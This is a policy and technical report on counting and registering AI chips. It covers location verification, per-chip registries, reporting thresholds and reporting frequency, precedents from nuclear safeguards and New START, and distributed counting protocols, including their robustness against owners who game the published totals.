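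The Chip Security Act would legally require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. In its original form, the requirement would apply to chips before export, starting six months after the bill became law. A licence holder who learned that a chip was not at its declared location, or had been tampered with, would have to tell BIS promptly. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

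One provision of the bill would go beyond checking locations by allowing the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips, including each chip's location and current end user, and to require licence holders to supply the information. This would effectively be a registry, but it would leave out the larger number of chips that stay in the United States, and the department would not have to create it.

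Location checks are better suited to detecting diversion than to counting. A chip can reply only when it has power and a connection, so one that doesn't reply may be in a crate, broken, disconnected by its owner for security reasons, or smuggled. A military or intelligence agency may also refuse to let its machines exchange messages with outsiders. Location also doesn't show who owns a chip. If one company sold its chips to another in the same hall, their reported locations would not change.

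### What happens when chips move

The table lists some common events and shows whether each kind of report would alert an authority to them. The entries apply if everyone reports honestly, the site register records only power, and the chips can report their location whenever they are running.

| Event | Seller reports | Owner reports | Site register | Chip location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company buys new chips | Yes | Yes | When power use rises | Once they are running |
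| It moves them to its own site abroad | Only if the rules cover that route | If it lists chips by site | When power use changes | Yes |
| It replaces old chips with faster ones on the same power | The purchase, but not the removal | Yes | No | Yes, if old and new chips both report |
| It sells chips to a small company | Only if the owner must report as a seller | A fall for the seller, and nothing from a buyer below the threshold | Only if the buyer's site is large | The move, but not the new owner |
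| It rents chips to a developer | No | Only if it must name customers | No | No |
| It scraps chips | No | Yes | Only if power use falls noticeably | They stop replying |

No column has a plain yes for every event. Owner reports come closest, but they also depend most on a company's own word. The other three sources can provide some of the evidence needed to question it. A seller's records show what a company received, a site's power use puts an upper limit on how many chips it could be running, and a chip's reply can contradict a declared address.

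Renting is the hardest event to capture. Of the rules discussed here, the November rule comes closest because it makes operators measure what they provide to certain foreign customers. However, it does not apply to data centers inside the United States or require operators to report customers from countries outside the restricted group.

### Following each chip by serial number

Several researchers have proposed combining these reports in a single register with an entry for every chip. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early, detailed version, intended to let countries check whether anyone had broken a rule about training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether the saved copies matched what the owner had declared.

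Inspectors can't sample chips at random without the register, and an owner could escape the system by using unregistered chips. Shavit therefore proposed monitoring the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The designer and manufacturer would give each new chip an identity, and the register would link it to an owner responsible for producing the chip on request.

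Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied a similar idea to export controls in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published by CNAS the same year. They recommended that BIS keep a registry of exported chips and inspect a random sample to confirm that the registered owners still had them. This use is narrower than Shavit's because an inspector would only need to find the chip and read its serial number, without learning what it had been used for.

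In 2024, Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that it would show how much computing power each owner had at any time. Later proposals tie the registry to stricter limits. For example, a draft treaty published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require all but very small clusters to be kept in declared, monitored facilities, with production of new chips monitored too. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, so nearly every chip would have to be found, whereas a registry for export controls could still be useful with many chips missing.

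The proposals differ in who would run the register and what it would be for, but a complete one would have to record roughly the same stages:

1. The packaging plant opens an entry when a chip passes its tests, and records the model and serial number.
2. The designer and the server maker record each sale. The entry passes to a new owner only when that owner confirms delivery.
3. The owner adds the address where it has installed the chip, and the name of the operator if that is another company.
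4. On resale, the old and new owners both report the transfer.
5. If the chip fails under warranty, the entry shows that it has gone back to the manufacturer, and the replacement arrives under its own serial number.
6. The entry closes when someone destroys the chip and supplies evidence, such as a certificate from a recycler.

Recording each chip by serial number would solve problems that totals can't. In the Megaspeed case, the gap between the GPUs imported and those Nvidia could find was only a number. With serial numbers, investigators would have a list of about 50,000 chips to look for, and if one turned up in a repair shop in Shenzhen, they could trace it to its last registered owner. Matching serial numbers would also show that the two reports of 10,000 chips passing through Singapore referred to the same chips.

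A database with an entry for each of the roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by the end of 2025 would be manageable in size, but keeping it up to date would take more work. If 4% to 9% of the chips failed each year, the failures would require 800,000 to 1.8 million updates, not counting sales or moves. Large cloud companies already keep electronic inventories and could probably send most updates automatically, but a university tracking 60 chips in a spreadsheet would find reporting harder.

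A bigger difficulty is that millions of chips are already in use. Suppose the register covered only new chips, no chips were retired, and the world's computing power kept growing 2.3-fold a year. Registered chips would then provide 57% of that computing power after one year, 81% after two and 92% after three. If growth were 1.5-fold a year, the share after three years would be only 70%.

Even 92% coverage would leave a serious gap, because the missing 8% would be every accelerator that already existed when the register opened. Anyone who wanted a large unregistered cluster could build it from these old chips. The register would therefore need an opening declaration in which owners listed the chips they already had, and officials could compare it with the designers' past sales. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to declare them unless the authority promised not to punish those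 who did.

The reports that BIS now receives contain some of the information for the first two stages, but BIS has no reliable way to link them. Foundries report quarterly totals for some designers. Exporters report monthly totals for shipments to American-owned companies in five countries. The product names may match, but without serial numbers officials can't tell which of the foundry's chips an exporter shipped. Adding serial numbers to the monthly reports would be a small step toward a register. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so companies and researchers can still argue for or against that change.

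## Setting the reporting threshold and frequency

A law that requires owners to report their chips must state how large a holding triggers the duty and how often reports are due. No country has yet set these two numbers for a general count of AI chips. But US officials and outside researchers have proposed thresholds for related purposes, and the largest is more than 40,000 times the smallest.

The smallest threshold is in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. The largest, 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, was the top tier of a draft US export rule from March 2026, which also had a tier at 1,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The Commerce Department dropped the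 draft a little over a week later, after industry objections, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | In H100s | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100e | 16 | Chips in one place or linked together |
| EU energy reporting, 2024 | 500 kW of computing equipment | 350–500 | One data center |
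| A 1 MW site (illustration) | 1 MW | 700–1,000 | One site |
| BIS remote-access rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 758 | Capacity for restricted customers at linked sites |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders, 2025 | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | One customer's orders |
| US draft, lowest tier, 2026 | 1,000 GB300s | 3,400 | One shipment |
| BIS guidance, May 2025 | 10 MW | 7,000–10,000 | One data center |
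| BIS proposal, 2024 | 10^20 operations per second | 50,500 or 101,000 | Machines on one fast network |
| US draft, top tier, 2026 | 200,000 GB300s | 680,000 | One operator in one country |

The conversions from power use 1,000 to 1,400 watts per H100, depending on server load and whether the figure includes cooling. The conversions from GB300s use TPP. Most of these thresholds determine who needs a licence or closer scrutiny. Only the draft treaty, the EU regulation and the 2024 proposal tie regular reporting to the threshold.

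The 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) has two figures because it did not specify the precision of the arithmetic, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The proposal counted a cluster's "theoretical maximum" speed "for AI training". The first phrase suggests the chip's fastest format, but the second could mean the 16-bit numbers common in training. A company with 75,000 H100s could not have told whether it had to report. For B300s, the threshold would have been about 22,000 chips at 8 bits and 7,400 at 4 bits. A threshold in TPP avoids this problem because the formula accounts for bit length.

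### Why 16 chips

Scher and colleagues derived their threshold from the training they want to prevent. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. An owner just under the threshold could therefore carry out a small run without the required monitoring, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

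The threshold also had to be high enough to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 partly because a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce, but they accept that the threshold might have to fall to 8.

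The treaty also has a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. This limit covers chips that are slow at arithmetic but good at inference. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s count as only about 2 H100e, but with 96 gigabytes each they would exceed the memory limit.

A threshold this low makes sense only for a treaty of this kind. Under it, a company may keep two eight-chip servers in its office without declaring them, but must declare a third. That level of detail is of little use to someone planning electricity supply or estimating a national total.

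### Coverage and the number of reporters

Lowering the reporting threshold covers more chips, but the number of owners who must report rises much faster. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With CoreWeave and SpaceX added, seven reports would cover about 78%. Chinese companies hold about another 5%. The remaining sixth, roughly 3.3 million H100 equivalents, belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't name.

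Nobody knows how many owners share that sixth, but its size limits how many can hold more than a given amount. At most 65 owners could hold 50,500 H100e or more each, because 66 would hold more than 3.3 million. By the same arithmetic, at most about 4,400 could hold 758 or more, and at most about 206,000 could hold 16 or more. The true numbers are probably far lower, since dozens of neoclouds may own most of the unnamed chips.

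The best evidence on smaller clusters is indirect. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up much of the total, to the 500 machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The fitted curve puts most chips in a minority of large clusters, so a register that started with the largest sites would quickly cover most chips. The curve is least reliable for clusters of 20 or 50 chips, which rarely attract publicity. Many of their owners may be universities and public laboratories. Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to more than 80% in 2025, so other owners hold only a small part of the total, but they might have to file a large share of the reports.

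BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect no more than 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, an average of at least 333 hours each. If 4,400 owners each spent 333 hours a year, the total would be almost 1.5 million hours, or the work of more than 700 full-time employees. A list of chips would take less time, though, because most of the questions in the proposal concerned AI models.

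For a national total, a threshold of about 1,000 H100e per owner looks reasonable. It would include the neoclouds, which a threshold of 50,000 could miss, without asking every university department to report. Sellers' records could give a rough figure for what smaller owners hold.

A new register could also start with a high threshold and lower it over time. Scher and colleagues propose locating clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. They acknowledge that this would give a government that wanted to hide chips time to split up its larger clusters.

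### Four sites of 700 chips

Whether a threshold counts sites separately or together can matter as much as the number it sets. Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 700 H100s at each of four sites outside the United States. Each site provides about 11.1 million TPP, just under the BIS rule's limit of 12 million. If the sites count as linked, their combined total is 44.3 million, nearly four times the limit.

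Whether the four sites are linked depends on the definition. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked under the BIS rule if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The 2024 proposal instead grouped machines by network speed, joining those connected at more than 300 gigabits per second, directly or through other machines. The draft treaty sets the speed at 25 gigabits per second and also groups chips that share a building or work on the same task. If 100-gigabit-per-second lines connected the four sites, the treaty would count them as one cluster, while the 2024 proposal would count them as four. Under the BIS rule, the answer would depend on how the company ran them.

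A company could avoid a speed test by slowing its connections. The treaty's 25-gigabit threshold is faster than most connections outside data centers, so it would rarely catch a private individual by accident. But training across distant sites is getting easier, partly because researchers have found ways for the sites to exchange results less often. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one site with 100,000. A reporting threshold of 10,000 chips per site would miss all 20. Even if splitting the work this way cost 30% more, a government set on breaking an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

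The US draft of March 2026 instead aimed to stop small groups of chips from being combined. According to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. An exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the recipient to accept software that prevented the chips from joining a larger cluster. This would work only as long as the recipient could not remove the software.

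A count of holdings is simpler if it ignores the network and adds up every accelerator that a parent company and its subsidiaries own. The company in the example would then have 2,800 H100s, however it connected them. Once over the threshold, it would list every site, including small ones, and an official interested in training capacity could ask about the network links. Adding by owner would miss a developer that rents 700 chips from each of four unrelated companies. To catch this, an authority would also need a total for each large customer, like the one Katten advises data center operators to keep for each restricted customer group.

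Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for adding up holdings across sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, a country can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities, but the exemption for plutonium and enriched uranium is limited to one kilogram for the whole country, however many sites hold the material. Uranium is weighted by its enrichment.

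### Why a fixed threshold drifts

As chips improve, it takes fewer of them to reach a threshold set in units of performance, so the threshold gradually covers smaller owners. According to the National Law Review, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed the BIS limit. A laboratory that replaced 300 H100s with the same number of B300s would go from 4.7 million TPP to 16.2 million.

A fixed threshold in chips or megawatts, by contrast, lets more computing power go unreported as chips improve. A thousand B300s have more than three times the TPP of a thousand H100s but count the same toward a chip threshold. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site that stayed just under 1 megawatt could have about four times as much computing power after three years.

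The largest clusters also grow, so a fixed threshold meant to single them out soon includes ordinary ones. By Epoch AI's measure, the single-site record doubles every seven months. At that rate, the threshold in the 2024 proposal would have had to rise about 11-fold within two years, from 50,500 H100s to roughly 550,000, to keep pace with the largest clusters.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Scher and Thiergart note that the owners of the most computing power will probably keep building the most capable models, so an authority interested only in those owners could raise its threshold as their holdings grow. To prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, it would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds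 each year. A model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At the same rate, the treaty's threshold of 16 H100e would fall below 2 after two years, which is about the level of one new chip. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on algorithms, because otherwise inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

Any reporting law needs a way to change its threshold. The 2024 proposal left updates to the Commerce Department. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A law could also set the threshold by formula, for example by raising it each year in line with the average TPP of new chips. The threshold would then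 equal roughly the same number of new chips each year, and owners could anticipate the changes.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

In a growing industry, a report that was correct when the owner wrote it soon understates the stock. If the stock doubles every D months, then for a report that is a months old

share of the present stock missed = 1 − 2^(−a/D)

Growth in AI computing power has slowed. Emberson estimated it at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. Both rates describe the computing power sold each quarter, but under steady growth the stock rises at the same rate.

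| Age of report | Missed if the stock doubles every 7 months | Missed if it doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2% | 1% |
| 1 month | 9% | 7% |
| 2 months | 18% | 14% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% |
| 4 months | 33% | 27% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% |

The latest quarterly figures can be up to four months old if owners have a month to file. Figures for the end of March would arrive at the end of April and remain the latest until the end of July. At the current growth rate, the reported total would be 7% too low on the day the figures arrived and 27% too low on the day before the next ones did.

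The authority can correct for much of this by scaling up the reported total. If it assumed a nine-month doubling time when the real one was seven, a four-month-old total would be only 8% too low after the correction. The correction works less well for a single owner, because each large site opens all at once. CoreWeave's power capacity grew by 12% in the second quarter of 2025, 26% in the third and 44% in the fourth. A report for the end of September would have missed 31% of the capacity the company had three months later, and an average growth rate would not have predicted that.

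Old reports are less of a problem when the authority compares declarations with sales. If every owner reports its holdings as of 31 December and every seller reports deliveries up to the same date, officials can compare the two in February without any error from growth after December. The comparison still describes December, so the main concern is how much an owner could do before the authority noticed a discrepancy.

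The IAEA sets its timetable by that kind of reasoning. It aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. A similar timetable for chips can be based on calculations by Scher and colleagues. They found that a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in just over a day, one of 1,000 in 12 days and one of 100 in 117 days. Their proposed treaty would require countries to update the register at least every 90 days. An undeclared cluster of more than about 130 H100s could finish a banned run between updates, so the treaty would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and continuous monitoring at declared sites.

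### Regular reports and reports of events

An authority can ask owners for a complete inventory at fixed intervals, a notice each time something changes, or both. Each inventory starts from a new count, so it corrects earlier mistakes. Notices keep the total current, but the error from a missed notice stays in the total until the next count. If an owner received 100,000 chips in a year and failed to report 2% of them, its reported total would still be 2,000 too low five years later without a new count.

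Companies can also end up sending a lot of notices. If 4% to 9% of chips fail each year, a company with a million chips would have between 110 and 250 failures a day. A rule could reasonably leave routine replacements for the next inventory and require notices only for larger changes.

The IAEA combines the two kinds of report. A country with a standard safeguards agreement first submits an initial report on all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports changes monthly, within 30 days of the end of each month. Operators also measure or count all their nuclear material, typically about once a year, and the country sends the results and a balance for the period within 30 days. The country must also report an unusual loss without delay and give advance notice of large shipments abroad.

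Under the monthly part of this schedule, a reported total of AI chips would be one to two months old, making it 7% to 14% too low. The delay matters less for nuclear material, because countries' stocks rarely double within a year. The annual inventory would be too infrequent for chips, because at the current growth rate about 60% of the stock at each inventory would be less than a year old. Owners would have to count their chips at least every quarter.

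New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a faster schedule. The two countries exchanged complete data every six months and generally notified each other of changes within five days. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier, and a country had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. If changes in AI chip holdings were reported five days late, the total would be only about 1% too low.

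This schedule would be hard to copy for individual chips. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first 12 years, or about 2,100 a year. Each was allowed 800 launchers and bombers, so this was about 1.3 notifications per launcher or bomber each year. At the same rate, the 20 million accelerators shipped by the end of 2025 would generate about 26 million notifications a year. Reporting whole racks of 72 chips would reduce this to about 360,000, which automated systems could handle.

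Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The United States then withheld its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An old list of missiles is still useful because the numbers change slowly, but a year-old list of AI chips would be missing more than half of the stock.

US proposals for AI chips have used parts of both systems. The 2024 proposal set quarterly deadlines on the 15th of January, April, July and October, and asked companies to include their plans for the next six months. At the current rate, the stock grows by 59% in six months, so the plans could have made up for the age of the reports if companies had followed them. CoreWeave's delayed data center in 2025 suggests that companies often wouldn't have. The new monthly reports on some exports are more up to date, but they record transfers rather than stocks.

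Having large owners report more often than small ones would make the world total more accurate only if small owners still reported fairly often. Suppose all owners' holdings grow at the same rate and owners have a month to file. If all of them reported quarterly, the world total would be at most 27% too low. If the five hyperscalers reported monthly and everyone else quarterly, the maximum error would fall to 18%. If the hyperscalers reported monthly but everyone else reported annually, it would be 28%, slightly worse than if everyone reported quarterly.

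## Keeping a running total across many owners

Calendar-based reports fall due on the same dates whether an owner's holdings have doubled or stayed the same. An authority could instead ask each owner to report once its count has changed by a set amount. Database researchers were already studying such rules when Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi formally defined the problem in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2008). They had in mind sensor networks, where radio drains the battery most, so they aimed to keep a central total up to date with as few messages as possible.

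Each of several sites sees only its own changes, and a coordinator has to know the total at every moment to within a set tolerance. For AI chips, the sites would be the owners and the coordinator would be the authority that keeps the total. The problem uses these symbols:

- k is the number of owners.
- n is the number of chips they hold in total at a given moment.
- ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the largest acceptable error as a fraction of n.
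- N is the total at the end of the monitoring.
- m is the number of changes so far, with each chip added or removed counting as one change.

The coordinator's estimate must always lie between (1 − ε)n and (1 + ε)n. In the usual model, messages arrive instantly and the sites communicate only with the coordinator.

### A step of 5,000 chips

Suppose 20 owners hold 10 million chips in total and the authority accepts an error of 1%, or 100,000 chips. The simplest protocol divides this allowance equally, so each owner's reported count may be off by up to 5,000. An owner sends a new count as soon as it differs from the last one reported by 5,000, and otherwise sends nothing.

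The authority adds up the latest reports. A silent owner's real count differs from its last report by at most 4,999, so the error in the total is at most

20 × 4,999 = 99,980 chips

The error is this large only if all 20 owners' holdings have changed in the same direction by just under the amount that requires a report. If ten owners have gained 4,999 chips each and ten have lost 4,999 each, the errors cancel out.

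If the total grew from 10 million to 15 million in a year through additions alone, the owners would send at most 1,000 reports in total, or about one a week each. The real number would be lower because chips arrive in bulk, and a delivery of 50,000 chips triggers one report rather than ten. The authority could also raise the step as the total grew, but it would have to lower the step if the total fell, since an error of 100,000 chips is 2% of a total of 5 million.

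Equal steps work well for the total but track small owners less precisely than large ones. A step of 5,000 is less than 0.2% of a fleet of 3 million, but an owner that went from zero to 4,900 chips would never report. The authority could instead have every owner report when its count has changed by 1%. The total would still be off by about 1% at most, and so would each owner's count.

*Online Top-k-Position Monitoring of Distributed Data Streams* (Mäcker, Malatyali and Meyer auf der Heide, 2014) describes how to track which sites have the largest values, which takes fewer messages than tracking the values themselves. It calls the range in which a site doesn't need to report a "filter". For example, an authority tracking the five largest chip owners could set a threshold of 700,000 if the fifth-largest had 900,000 chips and the sixth-largest had 500,000. Nobody would need to report until an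 owner crossed that threshold.

### An alarm at a limit

To enforce a cap, the coordinator only needs to know whether the total has reached it. Cormode and colleagues focused on this version of the problem. Their protocol uses large steps while the total is far below the cap and smaller ones as it gets closer.

Suppose 20 owners start with no chips and share a cap of 1 million. The coordinator divides half the cap among them, so each owner sends a signal for every 25,000 chips it adds. After 20 signals, the owners together have at least 500,000 chips but fewer than 1 million. The coordinator then halves the step to 12,500, and halves it again after every 20 signals. After seven rounds and 140 signals, it knows the total is between about 992,000 and 1 million, and raises the alarm. A fixed step of 500 chips would also keep the error within 1% near the cap, but it would take up to 2,000 signals.

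This protocol needs on the order of k × log(1/ε) bits of communication. Halving the tolerance adds only one round, so greater precision requires little extra communication.

### Counts that only rise

Tracking the total at all times costs more than raising a single alarm. If owners only gain chips and each reports whenever its count has grown by a fraction ε, the number of messages is

Θ(k/ε × log N)

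The Θ means that the number of reports grows in proportion to this expression. The logarithm appears because owners report after a fixed percentage increase, which represents more chips as the fleet grows. With a tolerance of 1%, each doubling takes about 70 reports per owner, or 1,400 from 20 owners, whether the total goes from 1 million to 2 million or from 10 million to 20 million. If the authority counted in H100-equivalents and the industry's total kept doubling every nine months, an owner growing at the same rate would report about every four days.

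No protocol without randomness can improve on this by more than a constant factor. *Randomized Algorithms for Tracking Distributed Count, Frequencies, and Ranks* (Huang, Yi and Zhang, 2012) showed that a randomized protocol can reduce the communication to Θ(√k/ε × log N). In this protocol, each new chip triggers a report with a small probability p. The coordinator adds 1/p − 1 to each owner's last reported count, because that is the average number of chips that will have arrived since then.

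Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The typical error in a sum of k independent estimates grows with √k rather than k, so each owner's estimate can be less precise. In the example with 10 million chips, an owner's allowance rises from 5,000 to about 22,400 chips, and p is 1 in 22,400.

In practice, randomization would eliminate fewer reports than these figures suggest. With that p, the total would be more than 1% off about a third of the time. To stay within 1% nine times out of ten, p would have to be roughly 1 in 13,600, and 5 million additions would then trigger about 370 reports instead of 1,000. The authority would also have to lower p as the total grew and tell owners its current value. Huang and colleagues proved that without such messages to owners, randomization improves efficiency by at most a constant factor.

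Random reports would also be hard to enforce. If each added chip had a 1 in 13,600 chance of triggering a report, an honest owner would have about a 1 in 20 chance of adding 40,000 chips without having to report. An inspector who found 40,000 unreported chips could not tell whether the owner had been lucky or dishonest.

### What retirements change

These bounds fail when owners also retire chips, because a count that can fall as well as rise may cross the same reporting level repeatedly. *Continuous Distributed Counting for Non-monotonic Streams* (Liu, Radunović and Vojnović, 2012) gives the simplest example, a single site whose count alternates between 0 and 1. If the site does not report a change, the coordinator's count is 1 when the true count is 0, or 0 when it is 1. Both errors exceed any percentage tolerance, so the site has to report every change.

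Arackaparambil, Brody and Chakrabarti (2009), in *Functional Monitoring Without Monotonicity*, proved a more general lower bound. For an alarm at a limit of τ (tau) chips, any protocol without randomness may need at least on the order of

min{m, mk/(ετ)} bits

The proof imagines an opponent who decides which owners gain and lose chips. Suppose the limit is 10 million, the tolerance is 1% and the 20 owners hold 9.9 million chips. If every owner gained just over 5,000, the total would reach the limit, so at least one owner must be set to send a message after gaining that many. The opponent gives the chips to that owner alone, then takes them away again. The total is back at 9.9 million, the coordinator has received at least one bit, and the opponent can repeat this indefinitely.

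Each repetition takes about 10,000 changes, so the number of messages keeps growing with the number of changes, but very slowly. A hovering count requires a message at almost every change only when the total is around k/ε or less, which is 2,000 chips for 20 owners (k) and a 1% tolerance (ε).

The fixed reporting step of 5,000 chips still works when chips retire. If owners add 1 million chips and retire 1 million each year, the total stays near 10 million and the 2 million changes trigger at most 400 reports. In the worst case, any protocol without randomness needs about 200 messages, so a better one could save at most about 200 messages a year.

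Tracking additions and retirements separately works less well. Liu and colleagues point out that small percentage errors in two totals can produce a large percentage error in the difference between them. Suppose owners have received 30 million chips and retired 20 million. If each figure can be off by 1%, the errors could be 300,000 and 200,000, and the stock of 10 million could be wrong by 500,000, or 5%. An authority that collected total additions and retirements would therefore still need a separate report of the stock.

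### When changes come at random

The lower bound assumes the worst possible sequence of changes. Liu and colleagues found that if the changes come in random order, or if a coin toss decides whether each one is an addition or a removal, about √(km)/ε messages are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. They also found that no protocol can do much better.

The protocol relies on the fact that a count that goes up or down by one at random takes about s² changes to move a distance of s. A large total therefore takes very many changes to move by 1%, so sites can report less often when the total is large. They need even fewer messages, about √k/(|μ|ε), if the count has a steady drift μ, which is the share of changes that are additions minus the share that are removals. For example, μ is 0.5 if three chips arrive for every one retired.

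Chip owners, by contrast, receive chips in large deliveries and may retire much of a generation at once. The formula for a count without drift is also a poor guide for a large fleet. For 20 owners and 2 million changes, it gives about 630,000 messages, compared with at most 400 under the fixed step. The figure is so high because the formula applies to a count that starts at zero and can keep returning there, where one chip makes a large percentage difference.

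### Variability

Felber and Ostrovsky (2015), in *Variability in data streams*, avoid assumptions about randomness by measuring how much the total actually moves relative to its size. They define its variability as

v = sum over all changes of min{1, |change| ÷ total after the change}

A change that leaves the total at zero counts as 1. The deterministic protocol needs on the order of kv/ε messages, regardless of the sequence of changes. The table applies this formula to 20 owners (k = 20) with a 1% tolerance (ε = 0.01). In the second row, additions and retirements are evenly mixed over time.

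| Path of the total | Changes | Variability | Messages, about kv/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from 10 million to 20 million, no retirements | 10 million | 0.69 | 1,400 |
| Same growth, with 15 million added and 5 million retired | 20 million | 1.39 | 2,800 |
| Hovers at 10 million, with 1 million added and 1 million retired | 2 million | 0.2 | 400 |
| Alternates between 1,000 and 1,001 | 2 million | 2,000 | Every change |
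| Alternates between 0 and 1 | 2 million | 2 million | Every change |

Hovering therefore takes few messages for a large fleet and very many for a tiny one. A year of hovering at 10 million takes fewer messages than one doubling. Bemmann, Biermeier and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about other monitoring problems in *Monitoring of Domain-Related Problems in Distributed Data Streams*, where the worst cases involve rapid and heavy changes that may be unrealistic.

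Felber and Ostrovsky also proved that variability stays low if the number of items removed so far never exceeds a modest multiple of the number remaining. AI chips easily meet this condition today, because most of those ever sold are probably still in service. Even if purchases had been level for ten years and every chip lasted four, owners would have retired only 1.5 chips for each one still running.

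Their protocol divides time into blocks. At the start of each block, the coordinator collects an exact count from every site and sets a step based on the total. For 20 owners with 10 million chips, the step would be about 1,300, and the next recount would come after 1.3 million to 2.6 million changes. The step is smaller than 5,000 because the protocol leaves a wide margin in case the total falls before the next recount. The upper limit in their proof is therefore five times kv/ε messages, plus a smaller number for the recounts.

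### Owners who react to the total

The analysis by Huang and colleagues assumes that the additions do not depend on the coordinator's estimates. Chip owners might break this assumption without meaning any harm. If several companies shared a cap and could see the running total, they would probably buy faster or slower depending on how close the total was to the cap.

Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, showed that someone who watches the published total can make the randomized protocol fail. The attacker adds items at one site until the published total changes, which means the site has just reported. Its reported count is then exact, but the coordinator adds 1/p − 1 to allow for items that arrive after the report. The attacker then moves on to the next site, so those items never arrive.

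With p at 1 in 22,400, each idle owner's count would be about 22,400 too high. After the attacker had gone through all 20 owners, the total would be about 425,000 too high, an error of more than 4% instead of 1%. In general, the attack makes the error exceed the tolerance by a factor on the order of √k.

*Adversarially Robust Distributed Count Tracking via Partial Differential Privacy* (Xiong, Zhu and Huang, 2023) had already described a protocol that could withstand such inputs. It adds random noise to hide when each site reports. The protocol needs somewhat more communication and, as Cohen and colleagues point out, works only if the attacker can see nothing except the published totals.

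Cohen and colleagues' own protocol is simpler:

1. The coordinator collects an exact count from every site and announces the total.
2. Each new item triggers a signal with probability p, and the signal contains no count.
3. The coordinator adds 1/p to the total for each signal it receives.
4. After k signals, it starts again with a new exact count.

The estimate depends only on how many signals arrive, not on which sites send them, so an attacker gains nothing by switching sites. The protocol withstands even an attacker who can read the messages, and it needs resources of the same order as the original. In the example, the coordinator would need a full recount after about 450,000 additions, or roughly every two and a half weeks if the total doubled every nine months.

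The new protocol is for counts that only rise, so it does not handle retirements. A fixed step of 5,000 chips handles them, and the attack can't work against it because it has no randomness to exploit. For a few dozen owners, these advantages matter more than the messages a randomized protocol would save.

### How well this fits chip owners

No known published work applies this theory to holdings of AI chips. Proposals for chip registries usually call for a report of every event instead. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposal to require reports when someone possesses, transfers or decommissions a chip.

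Owners could report every event without generating an unmanageable number of messages. At New START's rate, the world's accelerators would generate 26 million notifications a year, which is less than one a second. Cloud companies, unlike battery-powered sensors, don't need to limit how many messages they send. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the companies that make and sell advanced chips are fully capable of tracking and reporting transfers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects the cost of managing a registry to be small.

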